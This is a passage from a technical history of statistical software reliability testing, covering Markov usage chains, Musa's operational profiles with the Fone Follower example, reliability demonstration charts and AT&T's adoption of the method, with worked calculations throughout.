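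Over many sessions, each state takes up a steady share of the steps. If the menu's share is *m*, editing has a share of 0.8*m*, because users go from the menu to editing 80 percent of the time. Exporting follows a fifth of the edits, so its share is 0.16*m*, and closing has 0.2*m*. The shares add up to 1, so 2.16*m* = 1 and *m* is 0.463. Closing then takes up 0.0926 of the steps. Each session closes the program once, so an average session has 1/0.0926 = 10.8 steps, counting both opening and closing.

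Now suppose users close the program on only one in ten visits to the menu and edit on the other nine. All other probabilities stay the same.

| State | Share of steps, closing at 0.2 | Visits per session | Share of steps, closing at 0.1 | Visits per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 46.3% | 5 | 45.9% | 10 |
| Edit | 37.0% | 4 | 41.3% | 9 |
| Export | 7.4% | 0.8 | 8.3% | 1.8 |
| Closed | 9.3% | 1 | 4.6% | 1 |
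| Steps per session | | 10.8 | | 21.8 |

Sessions become twice as long. If exporting fails once in 100 attempts and nothing else does, the share of sessions with a failure rises from 0.8 to 1.8 percent, while failures per thousand steps rise only from 0.74 to 0.83. A flat list of operations and their frequencies, such as Musa's, would show only a slight increase in exporting.

In *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, Poore and Trammell (1999) warn that small changes in the probabilities can have large, unexpected effects of this sort. They advise engineers to calculate session lengths and state frequencies from a chain and check them with customers before testing. Customers may not know the probability of closing at each visit to the menu, but they can probably tell whether 22 steps is a plausible session length.

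### Recording tests and failures in a second chain

Whittaker and Thomason record the tests in a second Markov chain, the testing chain. It starts as a copy of the usage chain with a count of zero on every arrow. As testers run each session, they add one to an arrow's count each time the session follows it. If the program fails, they add a state for the failure, with one arrow into it from the step where the program failed and another from it to the next step, or to the end of the session if the program crashed. To get each arrow's probability, they divide its count by the total for all arrows leaving the same state.

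When programmers change the code, the testers start a new testing chain, so each chain describes one version. They can also keep a chain for the whole project to study how testing and repair are going.

The testing chain gives an estimate of reliability, *R*, as the probability of going from the start of a session to its end without entering a failure state. (This *R* has nothing to do with the improvement factor in the certification model.) Suppose testers run 100 sessions of the invoicing program and the moves occur exactly as often as the usage chain predicts. They visit Export 80 times, and it fails once without crashing. If *s* is the probability of getting from the menu to the end without a failure, then

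$$s = 0.2 + 0.8\left(0.8 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{79}{80}\right)s$$

which gives *s* = 0.990. Users always start at the menu, so this is also *R*. Whittaker and Thomason calculate the expected number of steps between failures too, which is 1,081 in this example.

Counting one failed session in 100 gives almost the same answer without a chain. The chain is more useful for predicting how reliable the program will be for another user. For the user who closes the program less often, replacing 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.978, if exporting still fails once in 80 attempts. The predicted failure rate per session more than doubles, and calculating it requires no new tests. This applies Brown and Lipow's reweighting to sequences of actions, and it makes the same assumption, that the failure probability within each state does not change between users.

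*R* is a poor guide when there have been few tests, because it equals 1 whenever testers have seen no failures, whether they have run ten sessions or ten thousand. Whittaker and Thomason tell testers to trust *R* more as the testing chain approaches the usage chain, and present their analysis as a supplement to existing reliability models.

### Deciding when to stop

To measure how close the two chains are, Whittaker and Thomason use a quantity from information theory:

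$$D(U,T) = \sum_i \pi_i \sum_j p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* in the usage chain *U*, *p̂*ᵢⱼ is the observed proportion in the testing chain *T*, and πᵢ is the long-run share of state *i* in *U*. *D* is zero if every *p̂*ᵢⱼ equals *p*ᵢⱼ. Testers cannot calculate *D* until they have used every arrow at least once. In two simulated series of tests on the menu, covering every arrow took 26 and 40 sessions. Testing can stop when *D* has fallen below a chosen limit and stays roughly level.

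A failure raises *D* because the usage chain has no failure states. In the invoicing example, the observed proportion of moves from Export to Menu is 79/80 instead of 1, so *D* is 0.0013. Another 100 failure-free sessions in the expected proportions would cut *D* to 0.0007 and raise *R* to 0.995.

Chance variation in the tests also raises *D*. If the test sessions happened to close the program on 15 percent of visits to the menu instead of 20, this alone would make *D* 0.006, over four times the effect of the failure. *D* is therefore a better measure of how thoroughly testers have sampled the assumed usage than of how reliable the program is.

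*D* also cannot reveal an error in the assumed usage, because it compares the tests with the chain that generated them. With enough failure-free tests, it will approach zero even if no customer behaves like the usage chain. Poore and Trammell point out that engineers can have a program record its field use as a chain. Comparing that chain with the assumed one would measure the profile error. If real users close the program with probability 0.1 and the engineers assumed 0.2, the formula gives 0.024. But it would give the same result if exporting never failed, and the error would then not affect reliability.

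### Memory, size and guesswork

In a Markov chain, the next move depends only on the current state. In the example, users return to the same menu state after exporting and after editing, though someone who has just exported an invoice may be more likely to close the program. Poore and Trammell's solution is to split the state in two, each with its own probabilities. Whittaker and Thomason's menu is already split into separate states for users who have chosen a project and users who have not. Splitting states works for any history that an engineer can describe with a limited number of facts, but each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

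Large chains are therefore common. Whittaker and Thomason say that many of the states are near copies of each other, so software can manage them. They also suggest leaving out detail. For example, treating "choose Print Report" as a single input removes the cursor position from the menu chain. The tests no longer specify individual key presses, so they may miss a fault in the cursor's movement. Whittaker and Thomason were still working out when such a simplification was worthwhile.

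A chain with few states can describe many different sessions. Walton and Poore, in *Measuring complexity and coverage of software specifications*, base a measure of complexity on the number of statistically typical paths. Poore and Trammell calculate that number from the uncertainty of the choices in a session, measured in bits. In the invoicing chain, each choice at the menu or after editing carries 0.72 bits, and an average session has nine such choices, for a total of 6.5 bits, or about 90 typical sessions (2 to the power 6.5). For the user who closes the program less often, the number is about 2,300. Poore and Trammell suggest using such calculations before programming starts, when designers can still simplify the system.

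The probabilities may be guesses. Poore and Trammell tell engineers not to guess, and call equal probabilities the mathematically neutral choice when there is no other information. But equal probabilities still assume a particular kind of user. In the invoicing chain, they produce sessions averaging 4.5 steps instead of 10.8, and failures in 0.5 percent of sessions instead of 0.8. The result also depends on how the engineer draws the chain, because if two arrows leave a state, splitting one into two raises their combined probability from a half to two-thirds.

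A more careful approach is to state only what the engineers know, for example that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3, or that users print twice as often as they export. An optimisation program then finds probabilities that satisfy these constraints and meet a chosen goal, such as low testing cost or high variety. Many chains can satisfy the same constraints, even if the long-run share of every state is fixed. An assessor could calculate the reliability for several of them to see how much it depends on the unknown probabilities.

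Practical limits on testing can introduce further errors. Some automated test equipment can handle only a limited number of inputs per session, and Whittaker and Thomason suggest changing the usage model's probabilities if its sessions exceed that limit. The test sessions are then shorter than real users' sessions, so the reliability figure needs correcting.

### The dispute over unit tests

Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, was among those who disputed Cleanroom's ban on unit tests. Random tests of a whole system can easily miss a fault in a rarely used part, such as the foreign-currency fault in the invoicing program. Without unit tests, only the reviewers are likely to find it.

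Cobb and Mills reply that programmers who debug one unit at a time often make changes that work locally but cause failures when the units are combined. They also say that logical verification takes less time and finds design errors earlier. In one early IBM project, about half of the program's functions came from verified code and the rest from debugged code. Mills and colleagues report that the verified half had a quarter of the errors and less than 10 percent of the severe failures. This supports verification, but unit tests might still have improved the verified code.

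Some Cleanroom developers in the study by Selby and colleagues felt that their programs had not been fully tested, and the researchers suggested adding tests that cover more of the requirements and code. Cleanroom made some allowance for rare but dangerous cases. Linger recommends a separate usage distribution for functions such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, so that testers can certify them.

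### Later use

In 1999, Poore and Trammell wrote that usage chains were used only in isolated pockets of industry. Cleanroom as a whole faded, and according to *Cleanroom experience*, a web page from the University of St Andrews, there have been no recent reports of its use. The page also states that reports of Cleanroom's success came mostly from its developers, and questions whether organisations with less skilled and less committed engineers could adopt it.

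Work on usage chains continued separately. The survey *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014) lists two tools from 2003 for testing with these chains, JUMBL and MaTeLo. It also lists a 2004 method that generates the chains from design diagrams, so engineers don't have to draw every state by hand.

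## Musa's method for building an operational profile, 1987 to 1993

A usage chain needs a probability for every arrow, and engineers often have to guess it. John Musa had rejected input-based models because nobody could give every input a weight, so he looked for weights that a company could collect. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, dates the operational profile to a 1987 book he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto. The profile was meant to make tests realistic, so that the reliability measured in them would reflect real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to find the profile and used it to plan development as well as testing.

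Musa's profile gives each operation a probability but, unlike a usage chain, does not record which operation follows which. Engineers therefore have far fewer numbers to find. A product with 50 operations needs 50 probabilities, while a chain with 50 states can need up to 2,500.

### The five levels

Engineers start with the organisations that will buy the product and work down to the operations the finished program performs. At each level they list the alternatives and estimate how often each occurs. They can skip a level that makes no difference, such as the customer level for a product with a single customer.

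The customer profile lists groups of customers who will use the product in the same way. A customer is whoever acquires the product, such as a hospital or a chain of shops. Sales records and market research usually supply the figures, but each group's weight should be its share of use, because a few large customers can account for more use than many small ones.

The user profile lists groups of people who do similar things with the product. These users are often not the people who bought it, and one customer usually has several kinds of user, including the staff who maintain the system. Engineers estimate the proportion of each kind of user within each customer group and multiply it by that group's share. If the same kind of user appears in several customer groups, they add the results.

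The system-mode profile divides use into modes, which are sets of functions that belong together in operation. A telephone exchange might have one mode for normal traffic and another for overload, and a power station might have a mode for emergency shutdown. Records from existing systems can show how much time each mode takes up. Each mode has its own list of functions and tests, because the same task may run under very different conditions in different modes.

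The functional profile lists the tasks that users want done in each mode. Engineers take the tasks from the requirements, before there is a program to run, and get their frequencies from an earlier version or from records of the work the product will take over.

The operational profile lists the tasks that the built system carries out. Designers may have split one function into several operations, or combined parts of several functions into one. Testers need this list because they can only run operations, and two operations that serve the same function may use different code and contain different faults. The functional profile is useful earlier, when designers can still drop a function that hardly anyone will use or schedule the most popular functions for the first release.

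### A worked example

Suppose the invoicing program from the earlier examples has 90 shops and 10 accounting firms as customers, and each firm uses it three times as much as a shop. The vendor wants to know how often people will export an invoice in a foreign currency. The programmers built this export as a separate operation because it requires a currency conversion.

| Level | Assumptions | Calculation | Result |
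|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 90 shops, and 10 firms with three times the use | 90 to 30 | Shops 0.75, firms 0.25 |
| User | Clerks do 90% of the work in shops and 10% in firms; bookkeepers do the rest | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 | Clerks 0.70, bookkeepers 0.30 |
| System mode | Month-end closing is 5% of clerks' use and 55% of bookkeepers' | 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.55 | Month-end 0.20, everyday 0.80 |
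| Function | Exporting is 5% of everyday use and 80% of month-end use | 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 | Export 0.20 |
| Operation | 5% of exports are in a foreign currency | 0.20 × 0.05 | Foreign export 0.01 |

In general, the probability of an operation *o* is a sum over every path that leads to it:

$$P(o)=\sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{m}\sum_{f} P(c)\,P(u\mid c)\,P(m\mid u)\,P(f\mid m)\,P(o\mid f)$$

where *c* is a customer group, *u* a user group, *m* a mode and *f* a function.

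Working in levels lets the vendor repeat the calculation for a single customer group. Foreign exports make up 0.6 percent of demands in shops and 2.1 percent in firms, and neither is close to the average of 1 percent.

The effect of an error depends on which estimate is wrong. If the firms account for half of all use instead of a quarter, the share of foreign-currency exports rises only from 0.010 to 0.014, because both kinds of customer employ both kinds of user. If 10 percent of exports are in a foreign currency instead of 5 percent, the share doubles.

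The formula also assumes that everyone working in the same mode chooses functions in the same proportions. Suppose that at month-end clerks never export, while exports make up 97 percent of bookkeepers' demands. The average for month-end is still 80 percent, so the table is correct for the present customers. But if the firms' share of use grows to a half, exports will make up 30 percent of all demands, and the table's method gives 27.5 percent. A vendor who suspects such a difference should estimate the functions separately for each user group.

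### Fone Follower

Musa's teaching example was Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service. Subscribers phone in and enter the numbers where they can be reached at different times. The service forwards their voice and fax calls to those numbers. It sends unanswered voice calls to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. Musa adapted the example from a real AT&T project, but changed the name and some details to protect the company's data.

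Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial that Laurie Williams built on Musa's course, give this profile and use it to divide 500 test cases:

| Operation | Probability | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.21 | 105 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.13 | 65 |
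| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 |
| Audit a section of the number database | 0.009 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0 |

### Explicit and implicit profiles

The voice calls in this table differ in whether the subscriber has a pager and whether anyone answers. Musa calls such properties key input variables. They distinguish one operation from another, and each has a few levels, such as "pager" and "no pager".

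An explicit profile assigns a probability to every combination of levels, as the Fone Follower table does. An implicit profile assigns probabilities to the levels of each variable separately, and the tester combines them. With five variables of four levels each, an explicit profile needs 1,024 probabilities and an implicit one needs 20.

However, an implicit profile gives the right probabilities for combinations only if the variables are independent, and in Fone Follower they are not. Subscribers without a pager answer 68 percent of their forwarded voice calls, and subscribers with one answer only 45 percent. An implicit profile would use the overall rate of 55 percent for both. It would put answered calls to pager owners at 0.23 of all demands instead of 0.19, and answered calls to the others at 0.17 instead of 0.21. Testers would write 115 test cases instead of 95 for answered calls to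 pager owners, and 85 instead of 105 for answered calls to the others.

This is a milder form of the mistake that produced pregnant male patients in Littlewood and Strigini's hospital example. Testers can avoid it by making the probability of an answer depend on whether the subscriber has a pager, without listing every combination.

### Dividing the test cases

The total number of test cases depends mostly on resources. The Fone Follower team in the tutorial wants 640 new test cases, or eight for every thousand lines of code. It has the staff to write 600 and the money for 800, so it settles on 600. The base product, the version for the American telephone network, receives the 500 in the table. The number of test cases for each operation is its probability times 500, rounded.

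Rounding leaves three operations with no tests. Musa says every operation should have at least one test case unless it is both very rare and unimportant, so adding and deleting a subscriber get one each. In later releases, only new operations receive new test cases, which are divided among them in proportion to their use.

Testers must then choose the details of each case, such as the number to which a fax call is forwarded. They divide the possible values into equivalence classes, sets of values that the program should process in the same way. For example, numbers in the local calling area form one class. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article, Musa says to choose among the classes with equal probability.

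Selecting the classes within each operation with equal probability spreads the tests widely and helps to find faults, but the tests then no longer follow the operational profile at that level. Testers who want an unbiased estimate therefore also need the real frequencies of the classes to reweight the results.

### Random selection in load tests

In Musa's method, writing 85 test cases for fax calls and choosing how often to run them are separate decisions. Testers start with feature tests, running each new test case once, by itself, and resetting the system before the next. After each significant change to the program, they repeat some of the cases as regression tests to catch new faults.

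Load tests then run many test cases at the same time, as in the field. A controlling program starts them at random times and picks each operation at random according to its probability. Each test case returns to the pool after it runs and may run again. Musa and Williams advise that load testing should usually last at least several times as long as the feature and regression tests combined.

In a load test of 10,000 demands, about 1,700 would be fax calls, so each of the 85 fax cases would run about 20 times. The repetitions are worthwhile because the state of the system differs each time. For example, a fax call may fail only when the database is busy with an audit. But repeating a case does not test any new forwarding numbers, so 10,000 runs drawn from 500 cases give less information than 10,000 new demands sampled from field use.

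Random selection also keeps the test profile steady, as Musa's growth models require. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) lists changes to the program and changes in the test selection probabilities as the two most common causes of rising failure intensity during testing.

### Rare but critical operations

Only one in a million of Fone Follower's operations is a recovery from a hardware failure, but a failed recovery could be serious. Musa therefore gives critical operations more tests than their frequency alone would justify. The increase depends on failure intensity objectives, which are the highest failure intensities that the developers will accept.

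Musa and Williams allow the whole telephone service 200 failures per million calls. They subtract 95 for the telephone network, 4 for the operating system and 1 for hardware, which leaves 100 for the Fone Follower software. The objective for recovery alone is 0.025 failures per million calls. Dividing 100 by 0.025 gives a factor of 4,000, so recovery gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

These two test cases are too few to show that recovery meets its objective. If there is one recovery per million calls, 0.025 failures per million calls allows one recovery in 40 to fail. A program that fails one recovery in ten, four times the limit, would still pass both tests with a probability of 0.81. To have 90 percent confidence that no more than one in 40 fails, testers would need 91 independent recoveries without a failure. That would take 91 million calls at the natural frequency, or about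 23,000 if the testers also make recovery 4,000 times as frequent in the load tests.

However, the extra tests distort the overall reliability estimate. Suppose one recovery in ten fails and the other operations fail 100 times per million. Customers would see 100.1 failures per million operations, because recovery is rare. In load tests with the factor of 4,000, recovery makes up about 0.4 percent of operations, and the testers would count 498 failures per million. They might delay a release because of this figure, which is about five times the rate customers would see.

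Testers can correct the estimate by recording failures for each operation and weighting them by use, as in Brown and Lipow's method. Each failed recovery then counts as 0.00025 of a failure, and the estimate returns to 100.1. But the weighted figure does not show that recovery fails four times as often as it should, so the developers need to report that critical operation separately.

### Finding the numbers

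Musa thought engineers worried too much about finding occurrence rates. In the StickyMinds article, he says a company's business departments often have data its programmers have never seen. Managers seldom approve a new product without a business case, which has to include an estimate of how much customers will use each function. System logs, earlier releases and similar products can also provide data. Developers can also add code that records which operations customers run, to collect better data for the next release.

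If there are no data, Musa and Williams suggest asking experts to make estimates and revise them over several rounds, a procedure called the Delphi method. They also allow engineers to group rare operations and give each the same probability. This makes little difference to the reliability estimate unless one of those operations fails very often.

Musa later taught a procedure whose five steps differ from the five levels of 1993. Engineers identify who or what starts operations, list the operations, review the list, estimate how often each operation occurs, and divide each rate by the total to get probabilities. The procedure omits the functional profile and uses customer types mainly to identify types of user.

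Identifying what starts each operation helps engineers notice demands that don't come from people. Musa's course slide *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* lists three kinds of initiator: users, external systems and the system itself. In Fone Follower, subscribers enter their numbers, the telephone network delivers calls, and the service starts its own database audits.

Engineers draw up the list of operations by consulting requirements, manuals, prototypes and future users. As a rough guide, each operation should differ from any other by more than 100 lines of code, because tests of nearly identical operations would mostly find the same faults. At least one expert for each type of initiator then checks that the list is complete, because testers will not try an operation missing from it.

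Most products have between 20 and several hundred operations, and Musa and Williams estimate about half a staff hour of work for each. At that rate, the 11 operations of Fone Follower would take less than six hours, and 200 operations would take 100 hours. They expect the work to last one or two weeks for a small product, and less after the first release. The StickyMinds article gives an estimated running cost of 0.1 to 3 percent of a project's budget for all of software reliability engineering, Musa's name for his wider method. These estimates come from the method's inventor, who also taught and consulted on it.

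In Musa's scheme, organisations check the profile against real use at a late stage. His 1999 maturity model has five levels for organisations adopting the method. They begin to use estimated profiles at level 2 and measure the failure intensity of released products at level 4, but measure field profiles only at level 5. An organisation at level 4 might therefore find that customers see more failures than the tests predicted, but be unable to tell whether an inaccurate profile was the cause.

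### How much the profile helps to find faults

Musa claims in his 1993 paper that testing by the profile makes a program as reliable as practically achievable in the time available, even if a deadline cuts the testing short. Musa and Williams illustrate the benefit with a system of two operations. Operation A accounts for 90 percent of use and operation B for 10 percent. Each has 10 faults, and the testers have 10 hours to find and repair faults at one an hour.

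If the testers divide their time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the number weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If they spend nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted number falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

But the example does not show that dividing time in proportion to use is best. Ten hours on A would leave no faults there and ten in B, for a weighted number of 1. In practice the last faults in A would take longer to find than the first, so some work on B would make sense. The best division then depends on how quickly the search slows down in each operation, as well as on how much customers use it.

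In the StickyMinds article, Musa also claims that a profile with errors is far better than none. The same example supports this for moderate errors. If A's true share of use is *p*, the plan based on the 90/10 profile leaves a weighted number of *p* + 9(1 − *p*), compared with 5 for equal division. The profile helps as long as A accounts for more than half of real use. The result is 3.4 if A's share is 70 percent, but 8.2 for a customer who uses B 90 percent of the time, which is much worse than equal division.

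Testers can use a rough operational profile to choose a good order for their work, but they cannot use it to estimate the failure rate accurately. In 1994, Musa published an analysis of how errors in the profile affect failure intensity.

### What a list of operations leaves out

Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argued in 2004 that Musa's definition was too limited for most industrial software, because operations alone do not adequately represent how people use it. They proposed an extended profile that also describes the data users enter and the structure of the data the program works on. For the invoicing program, that structure would include how many invoices a customer has on file. Two shops may save, export and print in the same proportions, but if exporting fails with more than 50,000 invoices on file, only a shop with more than that many will see failures.

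Musa's method can partly account for file size. Engineers could make the number of invoices a key input variable and split exporting into two operations, one for small files and one for large. But they would have to suspect in advance that size matters, and each added variable multiplies the number of combinations.

James Whittaker, who had developed usage chains, and Jeffrey Voas objected in 2000 that profiles neglect the operating environment. A program receives input from the operating system, files and other programs as well as from people. If the computer runs out of memory, for example, an operation that would otherwise have worked may fail, even though the user has done nothing unusual.

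Musa partly accounted for the environment. System modes can separate overload from normal traffic, and load tests let operations interfere with each other. His later method also has engineers list variations of a product for different platforms, such as Windows and Macintosh, and test them separately. But these measures cover only conditions that the vendor has thought of and can reproduce, and a vendor selling to the public has little control over what else is on a customer's computer.

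### Competing definitions

A set of university course slides, *Operational profiles*, defines the profile as a probability density over the entire input space, chosen to represent the inputs a program will receive over its lifetime. This density corresponds to *Q(x)* in the formula for θ and is much broader than a list of operations. If "input" includes stored data, available memory and everything else that affects the result, the definition already covers what Gittens and colleagues, and Whittaker and Voas, wanted to add. In practice, the disagreement is about which parts of *Q* engineers should describe and which they can safely average over.

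Heiko Koziolek's chapter in *Dependability Engineering* (Hasselbring and Giesecke, 2005) covers several ways to model a profile, including an extended operational profile, usage chains, and hierarchical chains, in which one state can contain a smaller chain.

By 2014 there were enough versions of the operational profile for Smidts and colleagues to classify them in the survey *Software testing with an operational profile*. The works they cite include profiles for single modules, for graphical interfaces and for deliberately injecting faults. The survey classifies a profile by what it contains, such as scenarios or a description of structure, and by where it sets the boundary of the software. Its other criteria are what the profile depends on, such as the code or the field of application, and when and how engineers develop it.

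The boundary can change a reliability figure considerably. A profile for the whole Fone Follower service would include demands on the telephone network, which Musa and Williams expect to cause 95 failures per million calls, but a profile for the forwarding software alone would leave them out. Both are operational profiles, so a customer comparing two products would need to know which kind each vendor had used. Smidts and colleagues also modeled how the classes and their elements fit together, intending the model as a basis for a standard, and identified many open questions about how to define and develop profiles.

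## Practice at AT&T and the standards, 1991 to the present

AT&T adopted Musa's method as a company practice in 1991. Its engineers set a target for a product's failure intensity, tested the product under its operational profile, and compared the measured intensity with the target to decide when to release it. Both figures depend on the profile. Two decades later, Smidts and colleagues surveyed what was still unsettled about operational profiles.

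### Setting a failure intensity objective

The target is called the failure intensity objective. According to Musa's StickyMinds article, engineers first agree on what counts as a failure of the product, then choose one unit for all measurements, such as calls or printed pages. Musa suggests basing the objective on an analysis of competing products and on a comparison of a similar release's failure intensity with its customers' satisfaction.

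Customers may care more about downtime than about the number of failures. Musa and Williams give the example of a system that fails 0.1 times an hour and takes half an hour to repair. In ten hours it is down for half an hour, so its availability is 95 percent. To reach 99 percent with the same repair time, the developers would have to reduce the failure intensity to 0.02 failures an hour.

The objective also helps developers decide how much reviewing and testing to do. Musa and Williams take the failure intensity a project would have at the start of system testing without any reviews, and divide it by the objective. The result for one ultrareliable system is 29,000. They expect early system testing to reduce the failure intensity by a factor of 8, and reviews of the requirements, design and code to halve it three times. That leaves a factor of 453 for further testing and for fault tolerance,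 which lets a system keep working despite a fault. The factors are planning estimates, and multiplying them assumes that each activity works just as well after the others have removed the easier faults.

### Tracking the ratio during testing

During system testing, engineers enter the failure times into a program that fits a growth model and estimates the current failure intensity. AT&T's toolkit had such a program, which also estimated the date the product would meet its objective. Musa and Williams recommend a new estimate every week when release is more than three months away, and every day in the last month.

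The engineers divide each estimate by the objective and plot the ratio. Fone Follower's objective is 100 failures per million calls, and early in testing the ratio is close to 16, or about 1,600 failures per million calls. Musa considers this normal. In theory the product is ready when the ratio reaches 1, but Musa waits for 0.5 to allow for statistical error. The developers must also have removed the faults behind any severe failures. If the deadline is near and the ratio is still well above 0.5, they can postpone some features, revise the objectives or work more hours.

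A margin of two is reasonable for sampling error. In Musa and Ackerman's project with 98 failures, the upper 95 percent limit was 1.7 times the estimate. The error from using the wrong profile can be much larger. The bookkeeper in the invoicing example sees about five times as many failures per demand as the shop, so a product released at a ratio of 0.5 under the shop's profile would have a ratio of about 2.6 for the bookkeeper.

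### The reliability demonstration chart

Developers often buy components that they can only accept or reject, not repair. Musa uses a reliability demonstration chart for these. In the procedure Briand describes in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation* (2010), testers draw demands at random from the operational profile and record every failure without correcting any faults. They multiply the amount of testing up to each failure by the failure intensity objective, which gives the expected number of failures by then for software exactly at the objective. They plot this number against the actual number of failures, and the chart shows whether to accept the software, reject it or continue testing.

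The chart is a sequential test, so the amount of testing is not fixed in advance. The consumer's risk, β, is the probability of accepting software that is too unreliable, and the supplier's risk, α, is the probability of rejecting software that is good enough. No test of reasonable length can distinguish software just above the objective from software just below it. The tester therefore chooses a discrimination ratio, γ, and sets the test to distinguish software at the objective from software with γ times as many failures. Briand recommends a ratio of 2 and 10 percent for each risk.

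After *n* failures in a normalised amount of testing *t*, the test compares how probable this record would be under each of the two failure intensities:

$$L=\frac{P(\text{record if intensity is }\gamma\text{ times the objective})}{P(\text{record if intensity equals the objective})}=\gamma^{n}e^{-(\gamma-1)t}$$

Each failure multiplies *L* by γ, and testing without failures reduces it. The tester accepts the software when *L* falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects it when *L* rises to (1 − β)/α. With the recommended values these limits are 1/9 and 9. Taking logarithms turns them into two straight lines on the chart:

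$$\text{accept if } t \ge 2.20+0.69n, \qquad \text{reject if } t \le 0.69n-2.20$$

Musa's worked example has an objective of four failures per million calls, which is also what Musa and Williams allow for Fone Follower's bought-in operating system. The software fails three times:

| Failure | Millions of calls | Normalised testing, *t* | *L* | Accept if *t* is at least | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
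| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 2.89 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 3.58 | Continue |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 4.28 | Accept |

The first two failures come early, and the testers can neither accept nor reject the software after them. The third comes late enough that they accept it. They could have accepted it sooner, at about 0.9 million calls, when the run without failures after the second one crossed the acceptance line. If there had been no failures at all, they could have accepted it after 0.55 million calls. They could not have rejected it before a fourth failure.

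Software between the two failure intensities may be accepted or rejected. By the usual approximation for such tests, software with 1.5 times the failures the objective allows has about a 44 percent chance of acceptance. Briand says the supplier's 10 percent risk applies to software with half the permitted failures or fewer. But with the lines above, it applies at the objective itself, and the risk at half the objective is about 0.3 percent.

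Both risks apply only under the profile that generated the tests. Suppose the invoicing program has an objective of two failures per thousand demands. Under the shop's profile, where its true rate is 1.4, the program would pass the tests about 98 percent of the time. Under the bookkeeper's profile, where the rate is 7.2, it would pass less than 0.1 percent of the time. A bookkeeper who relies on the shop's chart may think the risk of wrongly accepting the program is at most 10 percent, when it is 98 percent.

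### Approval as a Best Current Practice

Musa (1996), in *Software reliability-engineered testing*, reports that AT&T approved software reliability engineering as a Best Current Practice in May 1991. To qualify, a practice typically had to have been used on eight to ten projects, with large, documented benefits relative to cost. Two boards of senior managers then questioned the proposal, and about 70 project managers also reviewed the one for software reliability engineering. AT&T approved only five of the 30 practices proposed that year.

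A summary of the company's handbook, AT&T Bell Laboratories' *SRE BCP* (1993), gives a later date, stating that the laboratories' Software Quality and Productivity Council adopted the method as a "supported" practice in September 1992. This was probably a second step, after which projects could get help with the method. *A software reliability engineering practice* (Everett and Musa, 1993) describes the support arrangements and tasks that run through the whole life of a product. The full handbook was proprietary, but Bell Laboratories also issued a version for outsiders.

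The approval shows that managers with experience of many projects thought the method worth its cost, but they were judging the whole routine, of which the operational profile was one part. The routine also changed the testers' work. In the StickyMinds article, Musa recalls that AT&T put testers on the design team because design engineers saw little benefit for themselves in setting objectives and building profiles. The testers began to talk to customers and influence the product, which could have improved it even if the profile had been inaccurate.

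### Juhlin's configuration and usage profiles

A private branch exchange is a telephone exchange that serves a single organisation. Customers set up these exchanges in many different ways, and a test laboratory cannot reproduce them all. For an international exchange that AT&T was developing, *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) therefore splits the operational profile in two. A configuration profile covers how customers have set up their systems, and a usage profile covers what they do with them. Testers combine the two into a limited number of test environments, which have to resemble customers' actual systems and use closely enough for test results to predict reliability in the field.

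For example, a vendor might sell exchanges to hotels and call centres. The laboratory sets up one exchange like a typical hotel's and another like a typical call centre's, and runs a suitable mix of calls on each. Suppose transferring a call fails once in 100,000 attempts on the hotel exchange and once in 5,000 on the call centre exchange, because the call centre's queues are longer. Musa's list of operations would have a single entry for transfers, and its failure rate would depend on which exchange the testers used. With separate configurations, the vendor can give each kind of customer its own figure.

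The usage profile depends on the configuration. If testers combined every configuration with every kind of use, they would spend time testing hotel wake-up calls on systems configured for call centres, so they need a usage profile for each configuration.

Juhlin's method addressed part of an objection that Gittens and colleagues later raised, that a list of operations leaves out the structure of a customer's data. But each test environment stands for a group of customers, so a hotel with an unusual set-up may have a failure rate that no test environment reproduces.

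### The Definity results

Musa's main example of the method's benefits is AT&T's International Definity exchange, apparently the product Juhlin worked on. Between the two releases compared in the StickyMinds article, customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten, system testing time by half, and total development time by 30 percent. In two years of service, thousands of installed systems had no serious outages.

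*A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes the same product from within AT&T Bell Laboratories. Over five years, the developers had introduced several improvements, including incremental development and statistical testing based on an operational profile. In incremental development, programmers build and test a product in stages, so they can find many faults before system testing begins. Incremental development alone could have shortened system testing and reduced the number of problems that reached customers.

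The comparison between releases therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes. If the other improvements had reduced customer-reported problems fivefold, testing by the profile would account for only a further factor of two. Separating the effects would require releases that differed only in how testers chose their tests.

The 30 percent saving in development time suggests that more than testing had changed. Halving system testing would save that much only if system testing had previously taken 60 percent of development time. If it had taken 30 percent, half of the saving came from elsewhere. Some of that half could still be due to the profile, since Musa also uses it to direct design and programming effort, but incremental development is at least as likely an explanation.

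The tenfold fall is also hard to interpret because the number of problems customers report depends on how many customers there are and how much they use the product. Musa does not say in his summary whether the figure is adjusted for either.

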